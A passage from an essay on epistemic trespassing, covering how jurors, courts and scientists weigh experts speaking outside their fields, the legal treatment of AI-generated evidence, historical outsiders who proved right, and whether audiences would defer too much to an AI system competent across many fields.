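Jurors may judge witnesses more by how well they explain things than by their credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about touch DNA, the traces of genetic material that people leave on objects they handle. The researchers varied whether the expert had a doctorate or only a bachelor's degree in molecular biology. In the first and second experiments, the expert had either processed the evidence personally or supervised the laboratory. In the second and third, the expert was either a man or a woman.

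The mock jurors rated how satisfying they found the explanation and how much expertise they thought the witness had, then gave a verdict. Only satisfaction consistently predicted perceived expertise, which in turn predicted verdicts that agreed with the witness. The expert's degree and contact with the evidence had some effect on satisfaction but did not consistently change verdicts. The expert's gender made no consistent difference.

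People who understand a subject can often explain it clearly, so a good explanation is some evidence of expertise. But a mock juror who already thought the witness was an expert may also have found the explanation more satisfying for that reason. The first two experiments only measured satisfaction, so they cannot show which judgment influenced the other. In the third, Gittings and colleagues also varied how confident, clear and fluent the testimony was, which is a better test of whether the explanation itself is responsible.

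In every version of these experiments the witness was a molecular biologist talking about DNA, so the results do not contradict the experiments in which readers distrusted a professor from the wrong field. Only the witness's level of education varied, from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, and people may care much more about a difference of subject. But the findings are worrying for trials like Clark's. Meadow's horse race was a vivid and satisfying explanation, and a juror who judged his expertise by it would have trusted him most when he was speaking outside his field, about statistics.

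### Opinions from machines

A witness can now get an opinion on almost any subject from an AI system, and courts have begun to consider how to treat evidence prepared this way. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case, a social worker instructed as an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to help write assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that the AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the work much weight. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since proposed requiring experts to disclose when AI has produced or informed a significant part of their report.

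Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group behind the proposal, told a conference of expert witnesses in November 2026 not to wait for the rule. She thinks the main danger is "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". An expert who does this could sign a report that goes beyond their field without noticing. Cross-examination may expose the problem, because the witness has to defend the reasoning without help.

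In American courts, experts who use AI must already satisfy the judge under Rule 702 that the tool is reliable. The rules leave a gap when AI output is presented without an expert. For example, a technician might enter a photograph into a face-recognition program and tell the jury whom it matched, without knowing how the program works. In a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reported in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

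The federal advisory committee on evidence proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. If a machine's opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702 had a human given it, the party offering it would have to meet the same reliability standards. The committee invited comments from August 2025 to February 2026. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written responses, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

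Some respondents saw no problem yet that needed a rule. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the first draft's term, "machine-generated", was too broad. Respondents also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such evidence without a human expert to explain it.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to apply only to artificial intelligence. A party would have to give the other side notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced its answer. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. Furman reports that the committee remained concerned about the lack of cross-examination, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because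 a machine produced it.

The draft notes also include a question like the one the judges asked about the sheriff in Detroit. A judge should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether its makers intended this use. For example, a program that matches passport photographs accurately may do badly with blurred pictures from a security camera, which a judge would miss by asking only whether the program is accurate in general.

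Bellin would solve the problem with the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. If courts treated AI statements as hearsay, the police officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies that the existing exceptions are surprisingly good at separating the AI evidence that courts should admit from the rest. Both proposals would stop the police officer, but Rule 707 has the advantage of making the judge assess directly whether the system is reliable.

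Neither is law, and in May the committee decided not to advance its redraft and to consult technology experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Around the start of November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI. Even if officials revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

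## When were discounted outsiders right?

A court that excludes witnesses for speaking outside their field will sometimes exclude one who is right, and specialists in science and scholarship have made the same mistake. Geologists took more than fifty years to accept the meteorologist Alfred Wegener's claim that continents move, while most classicists accepted the architect Michael Ventris's decipherment of Linear B within a year or two. The wait depended largely on how easily other people could check the claim.

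### Alfred Wegener on continental drift

Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist and polar explorer. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He noted that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and that many of their rocks and fossils match. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic. He also cited traces of ancient ice sheets in India and other places that are now hot.

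Most geologists thought the continents had always been where they are now. They supposed that animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. Wegener correctly replied that continental rock is lighter than ocean-floor rock and would not sink into it.

Wegener was much weaker on what moved the continents. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too small. Wegener also believed that longitude measurements showed Greenland moving west by many metres a year, whereas the Atlantic widens by only a few centimetres a year. His critics were right about both mistakes, but they wrongly concluded that because nobody could explain what had moved the continents, the continents had not moved.

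Wegener was less of an outsider than his job title suggests, because he was an expert on climate and used ancient climates as part of his evidence. His profession also can't fully explain why geologists rejected continental drift. Frank Taylor, an American geologist, had proposed a version of it in 1908 and persuaded hardly anyone.

A few insiders supported Wegener. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, went to South America in the 1920s and found rocks that closely matched those at home. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested that hot rock flowing slowly inside the Earth could carry the continents. John Perry had used a similar idea against Kelvin over thirty years earlier.

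The delay ended when geophysicists found a good test of continental drift. Lava that hardens on the sea floor records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. If new floor forms at a mid-ocean ridge and spreads to both sides, the magnetic stripes on one side should mirror those on the other. Survey ships found this pattern in the 1960s. By about 1967, decades after Wegener's death in 1930, most geologists accepted that continents move.

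### Luis Alvarez on the dinosaurs

Luis Alvarez won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on subatomic particles. His son Walter, a geologist, was studying a thin layer of clay in Italy from the time the dinosaurs died out, and wanted to know how long it had taken to form. Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. If cosmic dust falls at a steady rate, a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium.

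The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the rock around it, far more than dust could explain. In 1980 the four of them proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight.

They could estimate the asteroid's size from the iridium:

1. The clay held about 8 billionths of a gram of iridium per square centimetre. Over the whole Earth, that comes to about 41,000 tonnes.
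2. Stony meteorites contain roughly half a gram of iridium per tonne, so the dust must have included about 80 billion tonnes of asteroid.
3. If about 22% of the asteroid ended up in the worldwide dust, it weighed roughly 370 billion tonnes and was about 7 kilometres across.

They made other estimates too, and settled on about 10 kilometres.

Many palaeontologists objected that the fossils showed a gradual decline, and some resented a physicist telling them about extinction. Alvarez was also disrespectful, telling The New York Times in 1988 that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists. His remark resembles Ballantyne's first defence of trespassing, that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which was false of palaeontology.

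Two palaeontologists, Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, explained in 1982 why a sudden extinction can look gradual. If a species leaves one findable fossil in every two metres of rock, the highest one found will lie, on average, about two metres below the level where the species died out. Rarer species will seem to disappear even earlier. The palaeontologist Peter Ward at first thought that ammonites, sea animals with coiled shells, had died out well before the clay formed. He kept looking and found them almost up to the clay.

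Luis Alvarez was an outsider to palaeontology, but his team included a geologist. Ballantyne uses the question of what killed the dinosaurs as an example of a hybridized question, one that spans more than one field. Physics and chemistry were as relevant as palaeontology to whether an asteroid had struck.

The team's proposal implied an enormous crater. Geophysicists working for Mexico's state oil company reported a possible one in 1981, but few of the people looking for it noticed. A group of geologists identified it as the right one in 1991, 11 years after the proposal and three years after Alvarez died. It is about 180 kilometres wide and mostly under younger rock. Some researchers still think volcanic eruptions in India contributed to the extinction, but few now doubt the impact.

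### Michael Ventris on Linear B

Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, most of them more than 3,200 years old. Archaeologists began finding the tablets in large numbers in 1900, and for half a century nobody could read them. Michael Ventris became fascinated by the script as a schoolboy, but he trained as an architect and never took a degree in classics.

Ventris relied heavily on two American classicists. Alice Kober had shown that some words came in sets with different endings, as Latin words do, and Emmett Bennett had worked out which marks were versions of the same sign. Ventris arranged the signs in a grid, so that those in a row seemed to share a consonant and those in a column a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. He used those names to find sounds for some signs and the grid to find sounds for many others, and was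 surprised when the words began to look like Greek.

By 1950 Ventris had believed for more than ten years that the language of Linear B was related to Etruscan, so a listener who trusted him then would have been misled. That year he sent leading scholars a questionnaire about the script, and Kober refused to answer it because she thought it a waste of time. She objected to guessing at the language before analysing the signs properly, which was a fair criticism of his work at the time.

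When Ventris announced his result on BBC radio in July 1952, scholars had reasons for doubt besides his profession. Most believed the rulers of Crete had not been Greek, and his spelling rules were so loose that a determined reader might find Greek words almost anywhere. John Chadwick, a Cambridge expert on early Greek, tried the sound values, became convinced, and offered to help Ventris, who lacked his knowledge of the language's history.

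The best test came from a tablet that Ventris had not seen when he worked out the values. The archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug it up at Pylos, in Greece, and tried the values on it in 1953. The signs beside a picture of a three-legged cauldron read *ti-ri-po*, which is very close to the Greek for "tripod". Words beside pictures of pots with three, four and no handles contained the Greek for "three", "four" and "without". Less than a year after the broadcast, it was very hard to explain the result as luck, though a few scholars remained unconvinced.

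### Aerosol scientists on COVID-19

In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It thought the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so it recommended that people keep a metre apart and wash their hands. If the virus could also float across a room, people would need better ventilation and, in many places, masks.

Medical guidance usually treated particles wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that fall quickly. Aerosol scientists, who study particles in the air, knew that this was wrong. In still air, a small droplet falls at a steady speed of

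$$v = \frac{\rho\, g\, d^2}{18\,\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is its density, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $d$ is its diameter and $\mu$ is the viscosity of air. A droplet of water 5 micrometres wide falls at about 0.76 millimetres a second, so it takes 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres. Even one ten times as wide takes about 20 seconds, long enough for a draught to carry it some distance.

Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Australia, organized a group of 36 specialists who warned the WHO in early April 2020 about airborne spread of COVID-19. The WHO's advisers on infection control were mostly clinicians, who wanted evidence from hospitals and pointed out that the virus did not seem to spread like measles. Their objections were reasonable, because knowing how long droplets float doesn't establish whether they carry enough live virus to infect anyone.

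The aerosol scientists were outsiders to medicine, but they were the experts on how particles move, so a clinician who insisted that a 6-micrometre droplet would fall within a metre was trespassing on their field. Morawska's group also had support from inside medicine. She wrote an appeal in July 2020 with Donald Milton, a physician who studies how respiratory infections spread, and 239 scientists, including infectious disease specialists, supported it.

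No single test ended this dispute. Investigators studied outbreaks such as one at a choir rehearsal in Washington State, where one singer had symptoms and 52 of the other 60 people fell ill. Touch and falling droplets alone can't easily explain such cases, but the cases don't rule out either route. The WHO acknowledged spread through floating particles more clearly in spring 2021 and began using the word "airborne" that December, about 20 months after the first appeal.

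Smith's related example on Noahpinion, from the same pandemic, is the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued publicly for masks when the WHO and the American public health agency were still advising most people against them. Both later changed their advice. Smith thinks outsiders can be useful in such cases because they are under less social pressure to agree. He notes that physicists who measured the charge of the electron once adjusted their results to stay close to the accepted figure.

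### Contests with blind judges

People remember these four cases because the outsiders turned out to be right, so the cases are as biased a sample as the famous failures. To find out how often outsiders are right, researchers need records that also include those who were wrong.

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone could compete for prizes averaging about $30,000. The companies' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of these problems. The companies judged entries against criteria they had published in advance, without knowing who had submitted each entry, so they could not discount anyone for being an outsider.

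Contestants found an acceptable solution to 49 of the problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay outside their own field, and 320 gave full answers. The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each step away from the contestant's field, a small effect that is only just distinguishable from chance. The evidence was even weaker when the researchers left out people who had entered as teams.

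Some winners came from fields surprisingly far from the problem. A specialist in protein crystals used a standard method from her own field to solve a toxicology problem that the company's experts could not. In another contest, the four people who found different ways to deliver a food-grade polymer included an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small agricultural business. But most contestants worked in fields close to the problem, with an average rating of 2.9, and people who knew nothing relevant had little reason to enter.

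The design of the contests also favoured outsiders. If a company's chemists have spent years on a problem, they have probably tried most of the ideas a chemist would have, so an outsider is more likely to bring a new one. Jeppesen and Lakhani's result is weak evidence about problems that specialists solve routinely, because companies don't post those.

### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders can simply enter a contest, but in ordinary science they may decide it isn't worth trying. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. It compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

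After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more. Their increase was largest, about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

The stars do not seem to have kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the main American funder, and three others edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been most accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that newcomers were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. They may have stayed away because they expected others to discount them.

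These outsiders came from nearby specialties, however. A biologist who switched from one protein to another could count as an outsider, and the study includes no case as distant as an architect deciphering Linear B. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central topics without overturning its existing ideas, so their success doesn't show that the star scientists who died had been wrong.

### Papers for a distant audience

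In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) measured how far the journal of each of millions of biomedical papers was from the places where its authors had usually published. The papers furthest from their authors' usual venues were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. They found an even stronger pattern in physics but none in patents.

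A random paper has a 10% chance of being a hit by this definition, so the papers that travelled furthest had a chance of about 35%, and roughly two-thirds of them weren't hits. Shi and Evans could also count only published papers. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, the outsider papers they accept will be better than the average outsider submission, and the discount itself will have made published outsiders look good.

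### Average attempts and best attempts

Scientists who move to a new field do worse on average (the pivot penalty), but outsiders can still produce many of the best solutions if their results vary more. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders' solutions to a problem score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and outsiders' score 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If both follow a bell curve, a random outsider beats a random insider only about a third of the time. But about 1 in 44 outsiders scores at least 90, compared with about 1 in 740 insiders.

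A company that runs a contest can ignore every entry except the winner, but a patient listening to one doctor, or a jury listening to one witness, hears only one answer and should care about the quality of the average answer. InnoCentive's 166 contests drew roughly 1,600 entries, and the companies paid for 75. Someone who picked an entry at random and believed it would have been wrong about 95% of the time.

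This explanation works well for contests but less well for Shi and Evans's result, because the pivot penalty also appears in the share of papers that become hits. The two studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. Hill and colleagues, who found the penalty, measured how much scientists changed the journals they cited, while Shi and Evans measured how far authors were from the journal that published them. A crystallographer who writes up a familiar method for toxicologists may cite mostly familiar work and still be publishing far from their own field. Outsiders may therefore do best when they apply what they already know to another field's problem, and worst when they try to become a different kind of expert.

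Shi and Evans also compared each paper with all others from the same year, not just with those in its own field. Some of the distant papers may have become hits because they appeared in fields where papers generally get more citations.

We also can't assume that outsiders' results always vary more. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university. Applicants who changed subject were slightly less likely to get in, even with similar grades, and those who enrolled took longer to graduate. If changing subject made exceptional success more likely, more of these students should have been among the most published or most cited in their year, but the study found no reliable sign of this. However, it covered only beginners at one university, who had much less expertise to bring from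 their old subject than an established physicist would.

### Claims that others can check

A claim is checkable if others can easily test it without trusting whoever made it. Blegen could try an architect's sound values for Linear B on his own tablet, so he did not need to believe that the architect could read the script. Mathematical proofs are also checkable, so mathematicians can accept one from an unknown amateur or an AI system.

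A good test should affect belief in a claim far more than the speaker's field does. Suppose a claim seems 5% likely. The imaginary adviser had a likelihood ratio of 9 inside their field and 1.5 outside it, so their endorsement should raise that to 32% if they are a specialist and 7% if they are an outsider. Suppose the claim then passes a test that true claims always pass and false ones pass 1% of the time. The specialist's claim is now 98% likely to be true and the outsider's 89%. If the claim passes a second, independent test of the same kind, both probabilities rise above 99%.

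Prizes can make an outsider's claim easier to check by fixing the test in advance, but this helps only if somebody accepts the result. As Jeppesen and Lakhani recount, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea to a stated accuracy. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a very accurate clock. One of his clocks lost only about five seconds on a voyage to Jamaica. The officials in charge of the prize demanded more trials, and Harrison was 80 before Parliament paid him the rest of the money.

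Specialists are often the only people who can test an outsider's claim. Blegen had the tablet, and survey ships belonged to oceanographers. An outsider may therefore need an insider to take the claim seriously enough to test it, as du Toit did for Wegener. Xiang and colleagues found a hint that an insider's support may also help applicants in admissions. The penalty for changing subject was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, although on the study's main measure this difference could have been due to chance.

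Pauling's claim about vitamin C could also be tested, but the Mayo Clinic needed years and two trials to do it, and the trials refuted the claim. The same kind of test vindicated Ventris. The best reason to use such tests is that nobody has to decide beforehand whether an outsider is likely to be right.

### Believing the wrong outsiders and ignoring the right ones

When audiences discount outsiders more heavily, they are less likely to mistakenly believe people like Pauling but more likely to wrongly ignore people like Wegener. They can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling such people apart.

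The choice also depends on what each error costs. Suppose acting on a wrong outsider's claim costs $W$ and ignoring a right outsider costs $R$. It is worth acting on the claim if the probability that it is true is higher than

$$\frac{W}{W + R}$$

Opening windows in a pandemic does little harm if the aerosol scientists are wrong, and may save lives if they are right. If ignoring them when they are right would be 19 times as harmful as opening the windows when they are wrong, it makes sense to open the windows if they are at least 5% likely to be right. For a cancer patient thinking of replacing an effective treatment with vitamin C, acting on a false claim is the more harmful mistake. If it would be 19 times as harmful as missing a real cure, the patient should be at least 95% sure before switching. Someone could therefore discount both claims equally and still act on only one.

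Easy tests can reduce both errors, believing wrong claims and ignoring right ones. Suppose that 100 outsiders make claims and five are right. Suppose also that the loss is 1 from believing a wrong claim, 10 from ignoring a right one and 0.2 from running a reliable test. The total loss is 95 from believing everyone, 50 from ignoring everyone and 20 from testing everyone. But if the loss from each test is more than 0.5, ignoring everyone is better than testing everyone. Specialists with limited time then have to choose which outsiders to test, and a discount is a reasonable way to choose.

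Specialists may also lean towards ignoring outsiders to protect their own reputations. A geologist who endorsed Wegener in 1925 would have looked foolish if Wegener had been wrong, while one who wrongly dismissed him shared the mistake with many colleagues. Audiences also more easily notice the outsiders they wrongly believed, because failed cures leave victims and failed forecasts leave records. An outsider who was right but gave up usually leaves no such evidence. Some scientists entered a subfield only after its star had died, which suggests there may be many such outsiders.

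## Would the discount restrain a delegate competent in most fields?

When audiences discount outsiders they sometimes ignore people who are right, but they also limit how much any one expert can get them to do. People who trusted Pauling on chemical bonds did not have to let him run a cancer ward. A delegate, meaning a person or AI system that others entrust to judge or act for them, might be competent in so many fields that this limit disappears. The argument for thinking so goes like this:

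1. A specialist influences other people's decisions by being believed.
2. Audiences believe specialists less outside their field.
3. So no specialist gets deference on every subject.
4. What justifies the discount is that the specialist's competence is limited.
5. A delegate who is competent in every field gives audiences no such reason to discount, so the discount would not stop them from deferring on everything.

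### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of people who only give advice, but some specialists have other kinds of influence. Frederick Seitz helped distribute tobacco money that affected what scientists studied, whether or not anyone believed him about smoke. A delegate who already controls a budget has the same kind of influence.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an expert's authority depends on what the public thinks. Watson rejects the view, which he attributes to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, that people have expert authority only if non-experts regard them as experts. The argument about delegates doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns who sways decisions, and people can do that without deserving to.

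Experiments support the second premise, at least when people know the speaker's field. Friedrich von Hayek doubted that audiences discount economists this way. At the banquet for his 1974 Nobel Prize, he said that a natural scientist mainly influences fellow experts, who "will soon cut him down to size if he exceeds his competence", whereas an economist mainly influences politicians, journalists, civil servants and the public. He complained that the press treats a prizewinner as competent on all the problems of society, and that the prizewinner may eventually believe it. Hayek was too confident that fellow experts would restrain natural scientists, since Pauling took his claims about vitamin C straight to the public. But he was probably right that the discount works best when some of the audience know the subject.

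The third premise follows from the first two only if the discount is big enough. Suppose a listener acts on a claim when belief in it rises above 50%. With $p$ for the listener's starting belief and $r$ for the adviser's rate of being right, Bayes' rule puts belief above 50% whenever

$$r > 1 - p$$

A listener who initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true will act on it only if the adviser making it is right more than 80% of the time, which rules out an outsider who is right 60% of the time. But a listener who starts at 45% needs an adviser who is right more than 55% of the time, and so will act on the same outsider's advice even after discounting it correctly. The discount restrains specialists only where listeners already have real doubts, and they may have none on unfamiliar subjects.

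The fourth premise is close to Ballantyne's call for modesty, which *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* quotes. Someone with all the relevant expertise would not need that modesty. The epidemiologist could be at most 54% sure that the lockdown was worthwhile, because she was a novice about its costs. A delegate entitled to be 90% sure about both the deaths and the costs could be up to 81% sure. Broad competence is most valuable on hybridized questions like this one, where each specialist ought to be modest, so people would have good reason to consult such a delegate and believe it.

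The fifth premise seems right for factual questions if a delegate is competent in every field, but a delegate competent in most fields is a harder case.

### An example with ten fields

Imagine a listener who has to make ten decisions, each in a different field. Each depends on a claim that the listener thinks is 20% likely, and the listener will act if belief rises above 50%. As in the earlier calculation, advisers are right 90% of the time in their strong fields and 60% of the time in their weak ones. An adviser endorses all ten claims:

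| Adviser | What the listener knows | Belief afterwards | Decisions swayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, strong in one field | Which field is strong | 69% in that field, 27% in the others | 1 |
| Delegate, strong in all ten | That every field is strong | 69% in all ten | 10 |
| Delegate, strong in eight | Which two fields are weak | 69% in eight, 27% in two | 8 |
| Delegate, strong in eight | Only the average accuracy | 57% in all ten | 10 |

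In the last row, the listener can't tell which two fields are weak, so they have to rely on the delegate's average, which is 84%. That raises belief to about 57%, just enough for the listener to follow the delegate in all ten fields, although belief in the weak two should be only 27%.

Suppose the delegate considers 100 claims in each of its ten fields, and 20 in each field are true. It endorses 8 false claims in each of the eight strong fields and 32 in each of the two weak ones, so the weak fields produce 64 false endorsements, as many as the strong fields combined. A listener who acts on every endorsement in the weak fields will act 88 times and be wrong 64 times.

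Across all ten fields, the delegate endorses 168 true claims and 128 false ones. If acting on a true claim gains as much as acting on a false one loses, a listener who can't tell the fields apart still does better to follow the delegate everywhere than to ignore it.

A small improvement in the delegate can also greatly increase its influence. If it were strong in only six fields, its average would be 78%, belief would rise to 47% and the listener would follow it in none of the ten. With a seventh strong field, the average becomes 81%, belief rises to about 52% and the listener follows it in all ten, including the three where it is weak. Real audiences would not switch so abruptly, because people start with different beliefs and need different amounts of persuading. But the example shows how an adviser can gain influence in its weak fields by improving in another.

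The result depends on the listener being unable to tell which fields the delegate is weak in. A human adviser who hesitates over an unfamiliar question gives the listener a clue. According to the Crooked Timber post *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. The post adds that even an adviser that reported its confidence accurately could still be wrong.

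Experience may not help much either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. If a machine predicts when it will finish a job, its user soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because all the user's experience concerns that one task. But someone who has used the delegate mostly in its eight strong fields has learned to trust it, and will carry that trust into the other two.

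Even a delegate that is strong in all ten fields could make mistakes that share a cause, such as a false assumption that it applies to every subject. Ten specialists, one for each field, would also sway all ten decisions and would be just as accurate as the delegate, with about 31% of the claims they endorsed being false. If the specialists made their mistakes independently, the chance of all ten decisions being wrong would be about 1 in 130,000. With a single delegate, that chance would rise to 31% in the extreme case where its errors always occurred together. The discount gives some protection against this by making people consult different specialists for different questions, but it would stop doing so if one adviser deserved to be believed on everything.

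### Human polymaths

A few people have been experts in several distant fields, and how others treated them is a partial test of the argument. John von Neumann was a mathematician who also did important work on quantum theory, game theory, computers and nuclear weapons. Herbert Simon trained as a political scientist and was also an influential psychologist. He shared the 1975 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics.

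In 1953 the US Department of Defense ordered a review of the Air Force's long-range missiles, and von Neumann led the committee of scientists that carried it out. According to Force India's *Against All Odds*, the committee examined what the sharp fall in the weight of hydrogen bombs meant for missiles. The Air Force gave intercontinental missiles high priority the following year. This is weak evidence of deference to a mathematician about rockets, because von Neumann knew a great deal about bombs and the rest of the committee could supply what he lacked. He also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which no president ordered, but presidents had plenty of reasons to refuse that were unrelated to how many subjects he had mastered.

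Simon's breadth did not win him automatic agreement either. He argued that people usually settle for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. Economists honoured him for his work on decisions, but many kept building models in which people choose the best option. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. He made that mistake in one of his own fields, since he was a pioneer of AI.

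Both men seem to have earned trust one field at a time, often with work that specialists could check, such as a proof or a program. This is very weak evidence against the idea that audiences will defer to a broad adviser on everything, because it comes from two famous men who were competent in only a handful of fields. They also had limited time, so most people with a question had to ask someone else. An AI system can answer millions of people at once on any subject, so its audience may never need a second adviser.

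### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Philosophers who write about deference use the term epistemic authority for someone who is much better placed than you to find the truth about a subject and can help you find it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which also requires you to correctly recognize that the person meets these conditions. Authority is relative to a person and a subject, while expertise requires meeting an absolute standard. A medical student could therefore be an authority on anatomy for a friend without being an expert.

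On the usual view, an authority has to know or understand more than a novice. Language models may not qualify, because many philosophers think they have no beliefs and so cannot know anything. Rico Hauswald observes that people nevertheless rely on them much as they rely on human authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes the three solutions Hauswald considers: deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the last. On his account, someone defers to a language model by treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this only if they are reliably related to the truth.

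Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, but it would be odd to call them an authority. The objection shows that the definition departs from ordinary usage, but not that people would be wrong to believe a reliable system.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine take the opposite view to Hauswald. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so high accuracy alone cannot make a system an expert. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, they allow AI only weak authority in certain contexts. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert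 and an authority.

If they are right, people should trust the hybrid and not the machine. But this could make trespassing harder to spot. A heart specialist who uses an AI system to answer a question about skin cancer may or may not be part of a competent hybrid, and the patient sees the same doctor either way.

Mizrahi has two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that they may be "bullshit machines", which produce statements without concern for whether they are true. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the article's title why such machines could not be reliable. That seems a fair question, since a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for the truth. Mizrahi's second argument is that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says.

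Much of this debate is about whether AI systems deserve to be called authorities. Milella and Cabitza (2026) instead use "authority" for the standing people give a system when they accept its outputs as convincing claims about what is true. The listener in the ten-field example gave the delegate this kind of authority based only on its accuracy. People could still treat an AI system as an expert on everything, even if no such system is ever a real expert.

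### Whether to defer to one

Lange asks when people should defer, which is closer to the question about the discount. He rejects what he calls AI Preemptionism, the view that a user should replace their own reasons with the verdict of any AI system that is a recognized authority. The argument for it is that if the system is more reliable than the user, mixing in the user's own opinion will usually make the result worse. Lange disagrees partly because a system's success may lead people to think it infallible and to assume it has already considered everything they know. He also thinks AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that warn listeners when a human adviser is unsure.

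He proposes that people should defer by default to a system that has proved its reliability, but withhold deference if:

- the question lies outside the subject on which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system has probably not considered.

The first condition is essentially the discount applied to AI. It works well for a program that reads one kind of scan, since a hospital can find out what its makers tested it on. It is much less useful for the ten-field delegate, because the listener does not know which two fields to exclude and will defer in all ten. Lange thinks few current systems meet his requirements, and his best examples are narrow, such as medical imaging.

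The condition about disagreement would help more. Suppose the delegate endorses a claim in one of its weak fields, and a specialist who is right 90% of the time there says it is false. Even if the listener still overestimates the delegate's accuracy at 84%, the listener's belief in the claim falls from 57% to about 13%, assuming the two advisers make mistakes independently. But the listener has to consult the specialist first, and people have less reason to seek second opinions from ten specialists when one adviser seems good at everything.

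Bell instead suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human advisers unless they differ in a way that matters to the question. He adapts a test for good analogies from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The features that two things share must be responsible for whatever we want to infer, and no known difference between them can undermine the inference. By this test, Goldman's advice on choosing between experts applies well to AI systems, because a good track record is a sign of reliability in a person or a machine.

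The discount for trespassing is poorly suited to AI systems. Human specialists are weak outside their field largely because mastering it takes years that they can't spend on others. An AI system does not learn under the same limit, so although it may be weak on cancer, a listener can't infer that from its skill in chemistry.

### Other reasons to withhold belief

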